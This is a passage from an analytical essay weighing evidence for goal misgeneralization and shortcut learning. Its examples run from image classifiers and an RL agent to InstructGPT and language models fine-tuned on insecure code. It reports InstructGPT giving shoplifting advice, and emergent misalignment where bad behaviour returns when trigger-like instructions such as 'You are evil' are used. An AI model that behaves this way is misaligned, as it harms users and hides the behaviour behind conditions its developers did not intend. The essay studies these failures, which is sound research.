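The second term pushes the network to keep track of where the partner is, and a network that has this information needs to learn little more to follow. The designers had therefore made one of the competing cues unusually easy to use, even though the term doesn't reward following itself and an agent that ran away from its partner could satisfy it equally well. Training another agent with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much the term contributed, provided the agent still learned to use its partner.

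"In the wild" therefore has a limited meaning here. Nobody set up the training to produce goal misgeneralization, and one of the team later said that the example took no coaxing. But the agent's designers chose a partner that was always right, because they wanted the agent to learn from others. Similarly, Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the end of each CoinRun level for reasons unrelated to goal misgeneralization. The agent example counters the suspicion that safety researchers rig their experiments, but not the broader complaint that whoever picks the training situations is responsible for the result. The agent's designers also suggested training with a wider range of partners.

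### A harmful answer that the labellers may have wanted

The other case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, the model without this fine-tuning, responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions, so the informative answer seems to result from the fine-tuning.

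Shah and colleagues speculate that few of the fine-tuning questions were harmful. On harmless questions, the goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same behaviour, so the two would have been correlated in training without anyone arranging it. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred harmful advice to a refusal. In that case, training rewarded the harmful answer, and the failure came from a wrong reward rather than from a wrong goal learned from a correct reward.

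One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers had disagreed, some favouring the harmful answers and others not. Preference training commonly turns such disagreement into a difference in reward. If a share $p$ of labellers would prefer a refusal, the usual formula gives

$$r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{answer}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.6$ the refusal scores 0.41 higher, and the model's advice would be goal misgeneralization. If $p$ is 0.4, the refusal scores 0.41 lower and the model did what it was rewarded for. The diagnosis depends on whether labellers preferred the refusal more than half the time, on questions they may rarely have seen. A member of Shah's team later proposed much the same test, asking how the labellers would have reacted to a polite refusal, and expected such questions to get harder as systems become more complicated. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT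 only as a possible example, which leaves one clear case where no experimenter planted the correlation.

### Snow, tanks and newsgroups

Many more examples come from image classifiers, and people often describe these cases as accidents. In the table, "natural" means that the correlation arose from how people collected or labelled the data, without anyone intending it.

| Task | Cue the classifier is said to have used | Origin of the correlation |
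|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | Snow | Planted |
| Tank or no tank | Weather or brightness | Undocumented |
| Christian or atheist newsgroup | Headers and author names | Natural |
| Malignant or benign skin lesion | Rulers | Natural, thinly documented |
| Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | The hospital | Natural, with planted versions as a check |
| COVID-19 on a chest X-ray | The source of the image | Natural |

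The wolf classifier is an exception, because its correlation was planted. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, selected 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They say they trained the bad classifier intentionally, to see whether people would notice the problem when shown which parts of a picture had influenced the answer. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing these explanations and 3 afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

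The classifier was also very simple. It took its inputs from an early layer of an existing network, and early layers mostly respond to local colours and edges, so it could probably detect snow much more easily than the shape of a wolf. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

*LIMEtree* (2020) casts doubt on the best-known picture from this experiment, in which the explanation highlights the snow around a misclassified husky. The explanation method tests a region's importance by painting it over with its average colour. For snow that colour is off-white, so the painted region still looks like snow, and the change in the classifier's answer doesn't reliably show how much the snow mattered. This weakens the explanation of that one photograph, but the pattern across the 60 photographs doesn't depend on the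 method.

The same paper by Ribeiro and colleagues contains a much less famous example, in which nobody planted the correlation. A standard collection of messages from internet newsgroups includes discussions of Christianity and of atheism, and the headers and author names indicate which subject a message is about. A classifier trained on these messages got 94.0% right on held-out messages from the collection, but only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects, where guessing would get 50%. After the researchers removed many of the features that don't generalize, it got 88.6% on the held-out messages and 69.0% on the websites. It still did much worse on the websites, perhaps because they differ from newsgroup messages in other ways too. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this fault.

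The tank story is older and has had more influence. In a common version, an army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks, and it seems to work perfectly until someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones. Armstrong and colleagues give the story as an example of a proxy goal at the start of their CoinRun paper. They link to a page by Fraser (1998), who tells it and then concedes that it "might be apocryphal".

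The tank story is probably an urban legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from 1992 onwards and traces their citations, which always end at another retelling. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the kind of tank and the cue, which may be clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have checked. A tank-recognition project of that period, which may have been the subject of the talk, removed overall brightness from its images, so it would have had trouble telling pictures apart this way.

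The essay also argues that such a mistake is less likely today. Programs now often standardize brightness, vary the training pictures artificially and start from networks already trained on a large and diverse collection of photographs. These steps make a network less likely to rely on overall brightness, but they don't help much against subtler cues that run through the whole picture, as researchers found with X-rays.

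### Rulers and hospitals

Medical images show many things that are not part of the disease. A public archive of skin photographs, for example, includes rulers, coloured circles, gel bubbles and signs drawn by doctors, according to *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images*. Rulers probably raise the same problem as the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, because doctors presumably measure a lesion more often when it worries them.

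The ruler example goes back to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page article in a dermatology journal. According to Shah and colleagues, Narla and colleagues noticed that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph showed a ruler. The classifier was real, but this observation doesn't establish how much of its success came from rulers. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a clearer effect from an earlier study, in which a network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them had drawn markings, and so produced significantly more false positives.

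An even weaker example on Shah and colleagues' list is a controversial attempt to identify criminals from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the non-criminals were smiling and the criminals frowning. This is plausible, but even if it is true of the photographs, it would take a further test to show that the network relied on smiles.

The hospital example has the best evidence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

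With rates this different, one can do well without looking at any lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 20% of the others did. If a program ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and breaks ties at random, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.91 - 0.20) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images and got 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

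To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they also set that difference themselves. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and they varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score on the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
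|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored at home, but this advantage disappeared elsewhere. Because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, each score in the last column could easily be off by 0.08 or more, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is not conclusive on its own. The gap between the last two columns is much firmer evidence. Here a planted correlation serves as a control for a natural one, so planted correlations are more useful than the sceptic allows.

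Accounts of this study often mention a metal token that technicians place beside the patient and that looks different at different hospitals. The evidence about the token comes from a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two main hospitals. The token helped, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia networks had also started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, which is one of the precautions that are supposed to make mistakes like the one in the tank story rare.

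Shah and colleagues overstate the case when they list "detect hospital" as the goal that the pneumonia network learned. Knowing the hospital doesn't help distinguish between patients at the same hospital, yet the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. Networks trained on one hospital alone scored 0.802 and 0.750 on those images, so the network trained on both had learned about as much about the patients as they had. It also did no worse in Indiana than the single-hospital networks, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, so the shortcut mostly made it look better than it was.

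Unlike the end of the level in CoinRun, the hospital gave the network information that it could not easily get from the intended cue. As with the ink marks, using this information improves predictions on the training data, so we learn little about inductive bias from the network's use of it. The example does show that strong misleading correlations get into real datasets without anyone planting them.

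People did contribute to this correlation. Part of the difference between the hospitals probably came from the researchers' own labels, because their program for reading Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to go to the radiology department. People made these choices for ordinary reasons, and the correlation was a side effect.

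Models trained to detect COVID-19 showed the same pattern. Those in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer misleading correlations, but models trained on one also performed well only on X-rays from the same source. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers removed known confounders by avoiding large age differences between the groups and cropping the images to the lungs. The networks still used the source of the data. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that a hospital might keep a particular machine in its COVID-19 ward, so the networks could infer the diagnosis from traces the machine leaves in its images.

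### Language models with two explanations to choose from

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher an arithmetic prompt with ten examples, each containing two unknowns. Then, given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" The team had planted the pattern in the examples, and many generations of models have appeared since, but the way they arrived at the prompt is still instructive. They reasoned that if a task requires gathering information, a model might come to gather it for its own sake. They wrote a prompt to test this, and one of them recalled that it worked immediately. They measured the result over 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, so it did not depend on one set of examples. Gopher could also do the arithmetic, since it gave the right answer after its pointless question.

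More recent experiments change the model's weights instead of its prompt. In some of them, researchers fine-tune language models on code with security holes. This data fits at least two behaviors the model could learn, writing bad code when asked for code or being malicious in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model trained on a narrow fault like this behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

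*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a way to influence which explanation the model adopts. During fine-tuning, the researchers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the start of each conversation. The insecure code then fits a new explanation, that the model should be malicious when told to be, and training no longer needs to change how it behaves without the instruction. The bad behaviour was very rare when they tested the model with the instruction removed, and also when they told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

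The researchers easily brought the bad behaviour back with other instructions. A developer who had not tried them might conclude that the model had not learned the behaviour at all. "You are evil" brought it back, which fits the intended explanation. But "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also produced some misaligned behaviour, though the latter contains no hint of malice.

The model had therefore learned a broader condition than the one its trainers had written. A likely reason is that two cues, the instruction to be evil and the presence of code, again always appeared together in training, so the data didn't show which of them the bad behaviour should depend on. *Inoculation Prompting* doesn't test this explanation in its comparison of instructions. A test could add ordinary coding conversations, with secure code and no evil instruction, to the training data and check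 whether the mention of code loses its effect.

The researchers chose both the code and the instruction, so they planted this correlation, and it can't show how often such correlations occur in ordinary fine-tuning data. To learn whether the broad condition is typical of language models, researchers would have to train several different models on the same data and give them the same instructions.

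### What it would take to count

Shah and colleagues propose measuring how often goal misgeneralization occurs by varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many cause it. They also suggest studying how the failure changes with the scale of the system. They did not do the count themselves, and nobody else appears to have published one.

In CoinRun, an experimenter could list the fixed features (the coin is next to a wall, the character starts on the left, there is exactly one coin), change them one at a time, and record the result. Each change needs a control to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Training a second agent on levels where the feature varies would show whether the changed levels are playable. The experimenter could also measure how quickly the original agent learns to play them, to judge its capability.

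The number of features has to be large. If an experimenter varies $n$ randomly chosen features and none causes the failure, the true fraction $f$ could still be as high as the value that satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence. Thirty harmless features would leave open a rate of about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300.

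Choosing features at random is hard because there is no agreed way to divide a training set into features. "The coin is at the end" could count as one feature or as three (at the far right, next to a wall, after the last obstacle). The fraction of features that cause failures therefore depends on the division, even for the same agent. Counting arguments about goals have the same problem.

Experimenters also cannot list features that nobody has noticed. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients with no errors on the test images. They discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one machine's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%),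 so the difference between the images was another possible shortcut, within a single hospital, that a list written before training would probably have left out.

It may be better to test networks on changes that really happen. Moving a trained network to another hospital changes many features at once, including ones nobody noticed, much as real use would. Zech and colleagues made five such comparisons with their naturally collected data, and performance was significantly worse at the new site in three. This is perhaps the closest this literature comes to a rate, but it measures how often networks performed worse, not how often they learned wrong goals, and both comparisons without a significant drop involved the small Indiana dataset. Testing at other hospitals also misses shortcuts that work at all of them. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube when they are X-rayed,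 so a network could learn to look for the tube, pass the test at every hospital, and still be of little use for untreated patients.

Any count would also have to include attempts that produced no clear example. Shah's team once guessed that a language model trained to summarize news might learn that stating real-world facts matters, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes did, but it behaved oddly in so many ways that they could not attribute a goal to it, and they left the example out of the paper. Published examples can't show how often goal misgeneralization occurs while cases like this go unrecorded. To measure that, an experimenter would have to fix the list of tasks and changes in advance and report every result.
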